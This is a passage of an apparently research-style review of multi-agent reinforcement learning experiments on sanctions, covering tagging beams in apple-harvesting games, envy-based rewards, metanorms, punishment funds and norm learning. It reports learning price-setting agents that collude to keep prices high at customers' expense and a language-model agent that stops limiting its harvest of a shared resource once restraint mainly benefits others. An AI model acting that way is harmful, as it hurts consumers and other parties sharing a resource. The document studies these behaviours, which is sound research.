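This makes sense for a selfish learner. An agent that has a patch to itself suffers the whole loss if it over-harvests, so it does better by holding back. Perolat and colleagues had already found that an agent alone on a small map learns to harvest almost optimally. They point out that lobster fishers, among others, also divide the water into territories.

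The other eleven agents exhausted the apples in the rest of the map. The beam protected one agent's patch, but being tagged did not teach the others to harvest carefully.

The researchers then gave the beam back to all the agents and changed the walls. On some maps, the apples grew in rooms with a single entrance, which one agent could guard. On others, the rooms had extra entrances or no walls. Inequality was greater where it was easier to keep others out, because the first agent to learn how to guard a room could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all the rooms were equally good, but never did when one room had denser, faster-growing apples.

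A group can therefore score well on sustainability because a few owners look after what they have taken, rather than because everybody harvests less. The equality measure is needed to distinguish these two cases.

### Enforcement or competition?

Tagging is enforcement if agents direct it at over-harvesters and so make over-harvesting less rewarding, and competition if they direct it at anyone who stands between them and an apple. A single hit can do both, and either could produce the same rise in sustainability. But the two explanations lead to different predictions, and the 2017 experiments provide evidence on some of them.

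| | If tagging is enforcement | If tagging is competition | In the 2017 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hit | Agents that over-harvest, more than careful ones nearby | Anyone close to apples that the tagger could take | Not reported |
| When agents fire | After over-harvesting, even if the tagger gains no apples | When removing a rival leaves more to eat | First in extreme scarcity, later in abundance too |
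| What tagging does to the tagger's own return | Lowers it, unless something repays the cost | Raises it | Raises it |
| What the target does afterwards | Takes less from thin patches | Keeps away, or carries on as before | The eleven agents without a beam kept exhausting the apples |

The third row has the clearest evidence. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents whose policies used the tagging beam (taggers) with agents whose policies did not (non-taggers), and compared their average returns. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every mix. An agent that cares only about its own apples should therefore tag no matter what the others do, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to tag. Yet the group's average return was highest when seven of the players were non-taggers.

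Agents tag more than is good for the group because the tagger benefits from tagging. This is the reverse of the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents punish too little because punishing leaves the punisher worse off.

Taggers did benefit non-taggers. When at least six players were not tagging, replacing one more tagger with a non-tagger lowered the other non-taggers' returns, even though one fewer player was tagging them. This is most likely because each tagger kept some harvesters out of play, which left more apples to regrow. That benefit would be a by-product of tagging, so it doesn't show that taggers were enforcing anything.

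The first row most needs data. A fair test would compare how often agents fire at over-harvesters and at careful harvesters who are equally close and have equally many apples within reach. Without that control, agents might hit over-harvesters more often only because over-harvesters spend more time among the last apples, where competition is fiercest. Another test would remove the beam after training. Agents that had learned restraint should still show some of it for a while, whereas agents that had harvested less only because they were absent should strip the map of apples at once.

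The evidence so far fits competition better than punishment. The agents could not recognise or remember offenders, they profited from firing, and they started firing after the damage was done.

### A crop that did better without the beam

If tagging helps mainly by removing harvesters, it should do harm in a game where the group needs as many harvesters as possible. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), which has the same lead author and year as the forbidden-berry experiment, studies such a game. The game has 24 agents and 685 berry plants of five colours.

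An agent can replant an unripe berry in a different colour, and berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour. Everybody would eat more if the whole field were one colour. But in the standard version, the agents are split into four equal groups, each with a different favourite, and an agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The agents therefore need a convention, a colour that most of them plant even though many prefer another.

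Agents have two reasons not to plant. At the start, planting a colour that few others support is probably wasted work. Later, when one colour is ahead, each agent does better by eating and leaving the planting to the rest. Even populations whose agents all shared a favourite colour stopped adding to it once it covered about 58% of the field.

An enforcer would have had plenty to punish here, and these agents were better equipped to do it than the agents of 2017. They had a form of memory, and each took on the colour it had last planted, so others could see which crop it had supported. They could have learned to zap agents that planted the wrong colour.

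Groups settled on a shared crop more fully when Köster and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to zap each other. They measured this by the entropy of the plants' colours, which is zero when every plant is the same colour and highest when all five colours are equally common. Agents zapped each other more when walls confined them to one quarter of the map, where they had to compete for local berries. When the field began in a single colour, agents learned not to zap at all.

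A hit in this game removes the target for 200 of 8,000 steps, the same 2.5% of an episode as in the apple game. The results are probably opposite because removing a harvester lets apples regrow, while removing a planter reduces the labour available. Köster and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it fits both experiments without requiring the agents to enforce anything.

### Agents that dislike falling behind

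Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents wanted. Their starting point was an economic model of fairness from 1999, in which people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. They turned it into a pseudo-reward. At each step, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the reward from the game, including any fees and fines, and eⱼ is a running total of agent j's recent rewards. The running total is necessary because agents rarely eat apples at exactly the same moment. It fades over time and grows with each new reward:

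eⱼ ← γλeⱼ + rⱼ

γ is the usual discount on future reward, and λ helps to set how quickly old rewards fade. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose an envious agent in a group of five has a running total of 2. Three of the others also have 2, and the fifth, which has been stripping a patch, has 10. With α = 5, the envious agent loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 to envy at that step, ten times the value of an apple. If it fires the fining beam, it loses 1 point and its target loses 50. The over-harvester's total drops to −40 and arouses no envy. The envious agent's own total drops to 1, so it now envies the other three slightly and loses 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. Including the point deducted for firing, it loses 4.75 in that step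 instead of 10, so firing is worthwhile immediately.

An ordinary learner gets no such immediate reward for punishing. The envy also arises at the right time for punishment, because an agent is ahead of the others while it strips a patch.

In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples from running out. The fining beam takes points from its target but leaves it in play, so the removal of harvesters cannot explain this result. The other agents must have changed their behavior, which makes the result much better evidence for deterrence than the 2017 recovery.

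Each hit destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples. The groups ate many more apples than ordinary learners did, but the fines wiped out much of that gain in the collective return. Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" and compare its losses to those in laboratory games with people.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. In Harvest, agents only have to stop doing something, and a well-timed fine discourages it. In Cleanup, a fined free-rider still has to discover cleaning for itself, and the fine does not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt (the β term) worked better there. In groups of five agents with guilt, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, without the losses from fines. But nearly all the agents needed guilt, because agents that have it are easy to exploit.

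### Does envy pick out the right target?

An envious agent reacts when others have more than it does. In Harvest, those others are usually over-harvesters, but an agent that carefully harvests a rich patch may also be ahead. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why defectors "might" receive most of the fines. Keeping out of the punisher's way may itself mean harvesting less, and punishers may avoid firing at each other for fear of retaliation. Their mathematical argument then assumes that defectors are the main targets.

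One of their smaller experiments suggests that envy leads agents to punish others whether or not they have done anything wrong. Two agents were in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button to remove the other agent's uneaten apples, but gained nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button even though the richer agent had done nothing except start with more apples.

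*Fairness over Equality* develops this objection for games in which the agents start out unequal. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a silent partner, it gets five years and the partner gets three. The betrayer has the worse result, so the formula makes it envy the partner it betrayed. If it had a fining beam, it would have a reason to fine a cooperator.

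*Fairness over Equality* addresses this problem by rescaling each agent's running total to lie between the lowest and highest values that agent has had so far, and comparing the results. A betrayer then counts as well off when its total is high relative to its own past totals. With this and two other changes, cooperation emerged faster in unequal games than under the original formula.

The finding on envy may also be less robust than it seemed in 2018. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), inequity-averse agents in Harvest were no better than ordinary learners at avoiding collapse. Collective reward peaked early for both kinds of agent, then settled much lower, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode. This suggests that inequity aversion is not enough by itself, though it does not refute the earlier result, which relied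 on strong envy and a fine fifty times the fee.

### Tests from 2026

The experiments of 2017 to 2020 are early work with small networks. Researchers have since returned to similar apple-harvesting environments, and some now treat tagging as part of the problem. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) tests a two-agent version of Harvest in which cooperation means never stunning the other agent and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow. Two cooperators each get about 0.3 points per step, while two defectors, which stun each other and eat all the apples, each get about 0.06. Because the defectors both stun and over-harvest, the comparison cannot show how much harm the stunning does. But the paper counts stunning as defection, which shows how far the usual interpretation of tagging has moved from punishment.

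A tagging beam also fails to stop much more capable agents from exhausting an orchard. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, put teams of five language-model agents into a harvesting game and told them that a zap would send its target back to a starting point and freeze it for 12 steps. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and every team exhausted the apples, though teams of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest. When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it concluded that apples it left to regrow mostly went to others, and it stopped limiting its harvest.

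*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) comes closest to measuring whom agents tag. Ten deep Q-learners play Harvest with a time-out beam and form opinions of each other by fixed rules. An agent loses standing if others see it eat one of the last two apples in view, and gains standing if it leaves such an apple alone. It also loses standing if it stands where no apples remain or fires at an agent in good standing. Its reputation, which is the average of the group's opinions of it, is added to its reward.

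This allows Wu and Silva to define punishment accuracy:

PA = hits on agents with a negative reputation / all hits

Accuracy was lowest among ordinary learners without the reputation system. Their average return peaked near 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50, and their sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. Like the 2017 agents, they had a beam, but their harvest did not recover. The 2017 recovery may therefore depend on details such as the map, the number of agents or the range of the beam.

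With reputations, the average return rose above 110 and agents spent less time timed out. Sustainability and peace improved together, whereas in 2017 sustainability had risen as peace fell. When all ten agents shared their opinions, accuracy was highest but equality was lowest. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then became everyone's target and had little chance to restore it.

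Accuracy is evidence of enforcement only when compared with a baseline. If 80% of the agents have a bad reputation, firing at random scores 80%. The reputation rules also penalise agents for hitting those in good standing, so some of the accuracy results directly from the designer's incentives. The same rules reward restraint directly, and all the groups had the beam, so the experiment cannot show how much of the larger harvest came from punishment.

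## Why would a self-interested learner pay to punish?

In the harvesting games, agents fired the beam because it left them more apples, or because their designer had made them dislike falling behind. Neither motive explains why an agent that cares only about its own payoff would give up some of it to punish another agent and get nothing back in that round. The proposed answers to this second-order free-rider problem all give the punisher some later or indirect return. They differ in where that return comes from and in whether an agent that learns by trial and error could discover it.

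### A rule that covers its own enforcement

When the same players meet repeatedly, how one acts now can change how the others treat it later. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes two classic ways to use this. Under Friedman's trigger strategy, players cooperate until somebody defects and then never cooperate again. Under Abreu's 1988 penal codes, a defection starts a punishment phase of a calculated severity, and refusing to carry out the punishment restarts the phase.

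In the five-player game with a fee and a fine of 0.3 each, the players might all follow one rule, which is to fine anyone who free-rides and anyone who fails to fine a rule-breaker. A contributor who doesn't fine a free-rider saves the 0.3 fee but loses 1.2 in the next round, when the other four fine it. Skipping the fine is therefore worthwhile only if the contributor values the next round's payoff at less than a quarter of this round's. The other four have the same reason to fine the contributor, because any of them that doesn't will be fined in the round after.

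If players fine anyone who skips a punishment, everyone has a selfish reason to punish, and nobody has to punish while they all follow the rule. The argument needs a game with no known last round. Nobody has a reason to punish in a known final round, so a player who skips a punishment in the round before won't be fined, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Players must also know the rule and expect the others to follow it, but independent learners start with neither that knowledge nor that expectation. To discover the rule, an agent would have to skip a punishment, lose points a round later and connect the two, which could only happen if the others were already fining those who skip.

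### Price wars between learning sellers

The best-known claim that learners can discover such a scheme comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning sellers set prices for competing products in a simulated market. The sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense, and defect by undercutting each other.

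With the demand formula in that paper, each seller earns about 0.34 per period if both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, and 0.22 if both charge the competitive price of 1.473, at which neither can gain by changing its own price for one period. If one seller drops to 1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price, the undercutter earns 0.41 and the rival earns 0.20. If one period of competitive prices follows, the undercutter loses 0.11, more than the 0.07 it gained. Punishing also costs the rival 0.11, compared with both going straight back to the monopoly price.

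The sellers could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the period before, which gives 225 possible situations. They tried random prices often at first and then less and less. Calvano and colleagues treated a session as finished once neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings this took about 850,000 periods.

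By then the sellers' profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for one period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier level. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish defections for a limited time and then resume cooperating.

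Two other results support this reading. A threat works only on sellers that remember what happened and care about later profits, and sellers without a memory and impatient sellers both ended up close to competitive prices. When the weight on the next period's profit fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and a gain of up to 12% could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one.

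### Did the sellers learn to punish?

High prices alone would not show that sellers punish undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction economists now use between "genuine" and "spurious" collusion. Collusion is genuine if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the sellers have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other.

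Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then switched learning off and tested what the sellers had learned. They found the same basic pattern. When they forced one seller to undercut the other, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers returned to their old prices, taking 4.7 periods on average.

But a forced price rise had the same effect. When the researchers made one seller charge the monopoly price, its rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, confirming an earlier finding by Epivent and Lambin. Enforcing a rule against undercutting doesn't require punishing a seller for charging more, though enforcing a rule against any departure from the usual price would.

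The return to high prices is weak evidence too. With learning off, the next prices depend only on each seller's last price, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, all 225 starting situations led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled price tables returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long.

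The next tests paired the sellers with new partners. Pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67 on a scale from 0 for competitive prices to 1 for monopoly prices. When the researchers matched sellers from different training runs, the average fell to 0.13. They also paired each seller with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the first undercut and then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the learners had undercut this rival. Each seller seems to have learned the habits of its particular partner, since a seller with a general grasp of punishment should have done better against a rival that punished.

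In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. It gained 0.035 on average, and the price war that followed cost 0.208. But they also computed the best possible plan against each rival, including plans that keep deviating, and it beat the learned behaviour by 17.5% on average. The price war therefore deters a seller that undercuts once and then returns to its earlier behaviour, but not one that can plan around its rival's reaction.

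This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions each seller was best responding to the other, at least in the situations that arose, and that sellers gave up only 0.2% of their payoff on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 check considered only one-step improvements. They also retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to establish how often a session ends with no profitable deviation.

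Other evidence suggests that the punishment is genuine. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds the pattern of punishment and return in every run that reached equilibrium play, with less variation than Calvano and colleagues found. However, this sample excludes runs in which undercutting is profitable, because those runs are not in equilibrium. Some of the excluded runs also had price wars, but these were too mild to deter undercutting and did not get harsher with more training.

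*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives the clearest example, in a smaller game with a monopoly price of 4 and a competitive price of 1. Q-learning settled on a rule that charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 last time or both charged 1, and charges 1 otherwise. An undercut therefore brings one period of low prices, and then cooperation resumes.

This rule is also self-enforcing in the way Abreu described. Suppose a seller refuses to punish and keeps charging 4 while its rival charges 1. Only two price combinations restore high prices, and this is not one of them, so the rule calls for a price of 1 again and the seller has only prolonged the price war. Punishing is the quickest way back to the monopoly price, and no designer has to pay for it.

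So learners can find punishment that pays for itself, at least in a small game with two players. But two sellers barely face the second-order free-rider problem, because neither can leave the punishing to someone else. With more sellers, a price cut meant as punishment also hurts those that did nothing wrong. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they added competitors, although three or four sellers still colluded substantially.

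### Metanorms

For larger groups, Axelrod proposed a mechanism in 1986 in which agents also punish those who fail to punish. He called this kind of norm a metanorm. *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability* (Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, 2012) describes Axelrod's game and adapts it for learning agents.

An agent that defects gains a temptation payoff and hurts everyone else a little. Each agent that sees the defection can pay a small enforcement cost to impose a large penalty on the defector. If it doesn't, others that notice can pay the same cost to impose the same penalty on it. Each agent has a boldness, which is the probability that it defects, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defector or an agent that didn't punish one.

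Axelrod's agents did not learn. After several rounds, his program compared their scores, copied the successful strategies, removed the unsuccessful ones and added random mutations. Mahmoud and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that norms in this model collapse in the long run because rapid replacement and mutation create too much noise. The method also requires every agent's score, which no agent in a decentralised system would have.

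In the learning version, each agent keeps its own running scores of three things: what it has gained or lost by defecting, what it has lost by punishing, and what it has lost in penalties for sparing offenders. It becomes bolder if defecting has brought a net gain and less bold if it has not. It becomes more vengeful if it has lost more by sparing offenders than by punishing them, and less vengeful if it has lost less. The worse a result is compared with the agent's own past results, the bigger the adjustment, up to a seventh of the full range. Occasionally the agent sets its boldness and vengefulness at random instead.

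With this rule, a selfish agent can learn to punish without any outside reward. In the five-player game, punishing a free-rider costs an agent 0.3. If one other player is certain to fine it 0.3 for not punishing, the agent does equally well either way, and if two are, it does better to punish. This incentive depends on other players seeing that the agent didn't punish. Mahmoud and colleagues let only an agent's neighbours see what it does, so an agent with few neighbours can leave a defector unpunished at little risk.

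The two players that fine the non-punisher also pay 0.3 each, so they need a reason to do it. A third layer of fines, for those who fail to fine non-punishers, would need a fourth to support it, and so on. Wherever the chain stops, the last layer of punishers pays a fee and gets nothing for it. If they learn to stop punishing, players in the layer below no longer risk a fine for doing the same, and punishment can break down layer by layer, from the last to the first.

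Axelrod's game avoids the regress by giving each agent a single vengefulness, which governs how likely it is to punish both defectors and those who spare them. An agent can't learn to punish only defectors, although that would serve its interest, since nobody penalises it for ignoring those who spare them. If agents could learn the two probabilities separately, the second would tend to fall to zero. Metanorms therefore protect punishment of defectors only because the designer has tied the two kinds of punishment together. A penal code doesn't have this weakness, because its one rule applies at every level, but its players have to know the rule first.

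### Paying for punishment in advance

Another weakness of metanorms is that vengefulness can drift downwards when nobody defects, because an agent that would punish then behaves the same way and receives the same reward as one that wouldn't. The drift can continue until agents can once again gain by defecting.

A penalty fund avoids this. In the version that Sigmund and colleagues studied in 2010, players pay into a fund before the game begins, and the fund later pays for fines, so contributors no longer have to decide case by case whether to impose them. As Dasgupta and Musolesi explain, second-order free-riders are visible even if there are no first-order ones, because everyone can see who has not paid in. The fund can fine them along with the defectors, which also ends the regress.

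The punishment fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish. If each of the five players pays 0.3 per round, the group spends 1.5 of the 10 units that full cooperation earns. Under peer punishment, the same fully cooperative group would spend nothing. The fund also has to exist before it can be used to force anyone to pay, and a player who contributes alone to an empty fund loses its money without deterring anyone.

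Once the fund is running, something has to hold the money, record who has paid and impose the fines. Dasgupta and Musolesi regard the fund as a first step towards central enforcement. It solves the problem largely by replacing peer punishment with an institution.

### When the surroundings reward the punisher

A punisher's payoff may also depend on how cooperative its surroundings are. *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) models this with two large populations, one of which plays public goods games. Each member of the other is a third party who watches one player and decides in advance whether to fine that player if they defect.

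Suppose that being a punisher rather than a bystander brings a third party an extra benefit of A if the player it watches cooperates, and B if the player defects. It pays the fee c only in the second case. Let x be the share of players who cooperate, y the share of third parties who punish, δ the fine and t the temptation to free-ride, which is 0.4 in the five-player game. The shares then change as follows:

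dx/dt = x(1 − x)(δy − t)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[Ax + (B − c)(1 − x)]

These are replicator equations, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the alternative. In the first equation, cooperation spreads when the average fine for defecting, δy, exceeds the temptation. With a fine of 0.8 and a temptation of 0.4, cooperation spreads only if more than half of the third parties are punishers. The second equation shows whether punishers do better than bystanders. If A and B are both zero, punishers do worse whenever anyone defects and their share shrinks, which is the ordinary second-order problem.

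| Benefit of punishing when the watched player cooperates (A) | Benefit when it defects (B) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | More than the fee | Everyone cooperates and every third party punishes, from any mixed start |
| Zero | More than the fee | Everyone cooperates, but some third parties never punish |
| Positive | Less than the fee | Both take over or both die out, depending on the starting shares |
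| Negative | More than the fee | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in endless cycles |
| Negative | Less than the fee | Both die out |

The cycles arise because players cooperate when there are many punishers, and being a punisher among cooperators brings a loss. Punishers then become rarer, defection returns, and punishing becomes worthwhile again.

Wang and colleagues present this as a way for punishment to emerge without reputations, repeated meetings or prior commitments. This is true mathematically, but cooperation is certain only if the benefit B exceeds the fee, and the model takes B as given without explaining it. The benefit must go only to those who punish, so a more cooperative environment is not enough, because bystanders enjoy that too.

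The tagging games do offer such a benefit, the apples a removed rival leaves behind, but it rewards attacks on careful harvesters just as much. Such attacks cannot happen in Wang and colleagues' model, where third parties can fine only defectors. They note that antisocial punishment might upset their results and leave it for later work. Their populations also evolve by a formula, so the model does not show whether an agent could learn from its own rewards that punishing benefits it.

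### Deep Q-learners with a refund

Dasgupta and Musolesi studied this question in experiments with learning agents, which they allowed to punish cooperators. Five deep Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, some agents decide whether to punish. Each agent uses separate small neural networks for choosing a partner, playing and punishing. The researchers ran every version of the experiment 20 times.

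An agent pays a fee of 10 points to punish another agent, which is fined 3 points. If the punished agent defected, the punisher gets a refund of either 7 points, for a net loss of 3, or 12 points, for a net gain of 2. It gets no refund for punishing a cooperator.

The agents also have public reputations, which are always accurate. Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reputation and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector adds 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. In some versions, agents use these reputations to choose a partner at the start of each episode. Nobody can refuse to play, so an agent that others prefer plays more games. In principle, the extra games could make up for the 3 points an agent loses by punishing a defector.

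No population learned to punish when the refund was 7, and all of them ended in defection, with or without partner choice. When the refund was 12, all of them learned to cooperate. The published version of the paper accordingly says that direct punishment works "when offering a net reward to just punishers". The summary of results in the earlier preprint by Dasgupta and Musolesi omits this condition.

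Reputation could not make up the difference, likely for several reasons. Being a popular partner helps little when everybody defects, since the agent just plays more games against defectors. The benefit also comes late, because an agent gives up reward to punish in one episode and may attract more partners only in the next. And the punishing network receives only what the two players just did, not anyone's reputation. When the researchers tried including reputations, defection took over. In a version with reputation but no punishment or partner choice, every agent ended up defecting.

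The experiment tested only the two refunds, so it doesn't show exactly where the change occurs. For an agent that counts only the immediate payoff, the change should occur at 10, where the refund covers the fee. A popular reputation might still make up for a shortfall of less than 3 points.

### More cooperation but less reward

With the larger refund, Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment by partners, third-party punishment by outsiders, and both together. Total reward here means everything the population receives in an episode, including refunds, minus fees and fines.

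| Arrangement | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest | Rare, and aimed at defectors |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower | More frequent, and still hits some cooperators |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Twice the opportunities, and still hits some cooperators |

The two rankings are opposite because the population's loss depends on who gets punished. When an agent punishes a defector, it gains a net 2 and the target loses 3, so the population loses 1. When it punishes a cooperator, it loses 10 and the target loses 3, so the population loses 13, as much as from 13 correct punishments. A population can therefore cooperate slightly more but have a much lower total reward.

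For roughly the first 140 episodes, populations with direct punishment punished more than any others, and a smaller share of their punishment went to defectors. Agents lost points whether they had cooperated or defected, so they had little reason to learn to cooperate, and total reward fell.

Widespread defection then gave the agents many chances to practice punishing. An agent that punished regardless of what its target had done would break even if five in six targets were defectors, and one that punished only defectors could collect 2 points from nearly every opportunity. From about episode 140, agents quickly learned to punish defectors and leave cooperators alone. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350, and by episode 475 these populations were punishing less than any others. Because punishment had become so rare, some defection survived, at about 10% in the versions with partner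 choice.

In third-party populations, by contrast, more of the early punishment went to defectors, so cooperation took hold sooner, and these populations led on total reward until about episode 412. But defectors became scarce before all the agents had learned whom to punish, and the population kept losing 13 points for each mistaken punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents had too few examples left to finish learning.

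Agents learned to aim punishment at defectors fastest under the combined arrangement, doing so within the first 100 episodes. This arrangement doubled the number of chances to punish, which probably made it clearer to agents what the others would punish, but it also doubled the number of chances to punish a cooperator.

Some of the difference between direct and third-party punishment may come from the information agents had. The researchers gave each arrangement whatever information had worked best for it in earlier trials, so agents could see reputations while playing in the third-party and combined versions, but not in the direct one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing reputations from the effect of who does the punishing.

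Once punishing was profitable, partner choice did raise both cooperation and total reward under direct punishment. It also smoothed out small swings late in training, in which defection rose again and agents reduced it by punishing. These swings were much like the cycles in Wang and colleagues' model. Agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time, and under direct punishment they came to favour partners that had punished defectors. With third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed the rise of cooperation, perhaps because it gave agents more to learn.

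Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like populations of five. However, group size matters to second-order free-riding mainly when several agents could punish the same defector and each can leave it to the others. Here the program assigns one potential punisher to each target, or two in the combined version, whatever the population size. Wang and colleagues' third parties also watch one player each, so neither study shows what would happen if many agents could punish the same defector.

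### Where the punisher's reward comes from

Dasgupta and Musolesi's refund is too large to come from the offender, although they compare it to societies in which a punisher may take the offender's property. The offender loses 3 points and the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 have to come from outside the game. Even if the punisher could keep the whole fine, it would still be 7 points down, and these agents stopped punishing when they were only 3 down.

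In Köster and colleagues' game of forbidden berries, the punisher's reward equalled the offender's loss and exceeded the fee for punishing, so the points taken from the offender could fund the reward. But an agent that keeps whatever it takes profits just as much from robbing an innocent agent. In both experiments, the program decided which targets counted as offenders and rewarded punishers only for hitting those. The designer therefore supplied the judgment of who had offended as well as the points.

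The two-seller pricing games are the best evidence so far that punishing can benefit the punisher without outside help. The sellers receive only their own profits, and in the smallest game, joining the price war is also how a seller ends it. For larger groups, each answer still depends on something that selfish learners did not produce themselves: a rule everyone already knows, a trait the designer has linked to another trait, a fund that already exists, or a private benefit from punishing defectors.

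## How can agents learn from one another's sanctions what to punish?

An agent that enforces a rule has to know which acts to punish and how to punish them. In the forbidden-berry game, the program marked every offender, so the agents only had to learn how to catch and hit whoever was marked. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the published version of that experiment, found that agents learned this sooner when their group also had a pointless rule to enforce. In a design by Vinitsky and colleagues, the program doesn't mark anyone as an offender, and agents learn from one another's punishments what their group disapproves of.

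### Practice on a pointless rule

Each population in the berry game has 12 agents, and the program draws eight of them at random for every episode of 1,000 steps. A berry is worth 4 points, but only 1 once the poison from a pink berry has taken effect. A poisoned agent therefore earns 3 fewer points per berry, so after twelve berries the poison has lowered its score by 36 points, about as much as a single fine of 35.

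The mark on an offender is a change of colour that only the other agents can see, and it lasts until one of them hits the offender. A justified hit rewards the punisher, but the group loses 20 points for each justified hit and 55 for each mistaken one.

Köster and colleagues trained populations under three sets of rules. They call a rule against something harmless a "silly rule", and their everyday examples are rules about hairstyles and about gestures in polite company.

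| Condition | Forbidden berries | Populations | Time spent poisoned | Collective return, after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 | Never falls | Lowest once early learning is over |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | 15 | Falls | Higher |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | 15 | Falls faster and further | Highest in the middle of training |

Groups with the silly rule did better for a good part of training, even though their agents gave up a perfectly good food and the group lost another 20 points whenever one of them was punished for eating it. Köster and colleagues split training into ten periods and compared the collective return in each. The silly-rule groups were significantly ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the leads in the fourth and fifth remain significant after a correction for making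 ten comparisons. The groups had no significant advantage in the last four periods, so the extra rule seems to have sped up learning without changing the collective return they eventually reached.

The proposed explanation is that agents can use the same skill to enforce any rule, since chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whatever that agent ate. But they must learn to obey each rule separately, by recognising the forbidden colour and leaving those berries alone. If all 24 colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random breaks a rule with one berry in 24 when one colour is forbidden, and one in 12 when two are. A second rule therefore gives the other agents about twice as many marked targets to practise on. Once they can hit offenders quickly and reliably, an agent that eats a pink berry is fined soon afterwards and is much more likely to connect the fine with the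 berry.

The results fit this account. Before agents learned to comply, hits on marked agents rose more in groups with two rules than in groups with one. Late in training, the groups with two rules also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many of the berries around them were forbidden.

Populations that punish more early in training should also spend less time poisoned later. In populations with only the important rule, the correlation between punishment in the first fifth of training and time spent poisoned in the second fifth was −0.79. In populations that also had the silly rule, it was −0.39, which could be chance (p = 0.15).

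Köster and colleagues then tested agents one at a time. They copied each agent at 20 points in training, switched learning off and put each copy in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. They measured how many steps, up to 30, the copy took to eat the berry or zap the agent. Agents from silly-rule populations were quicker to zap a marked agent and more likely to avoid the pink berry than agents trained with only the important rule. Since each copy was tested without neighbours, this difference must come from what the agents had learned rather than from how their neighbours were behaving.

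The conditions differed only in the extra rule, so there is good evidence that the rule helped. The explanation that it helped by providing practice is well supported but less certain, because the correlations within each condition might have another cause. A more direct test would train agents to hit marked targets before putting them in a population with only the important rule. If practice explains the benefit, those populations should learn as fast as the ones with the silly rule.

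The experiment also had only one silly rule, so it cannot show how many such rules a group could add before their drawbacks outweigh what agents learn from them. Groups whose members already punish the right acts would presumably gain nothing from even one. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that punishment would arise without a reward from the designer.

### Reading the group's opinion from its punishments

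Vinitsky and colleagues call their design the Classifier Norm Model. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to separate scenes by whether the group would punish in them.

Agents can learn what to punish from a public record of who punished whom. Whenever an agent has another in range and its beam is ready, it has an opportunity to sanction. Firing is recorded as disapproval (z = 1) and not firing as approval (z = 0), so decisions not to punish also count as evidence. Every agent receives every record, together with the image c that the potential punisher saw just before it decided.

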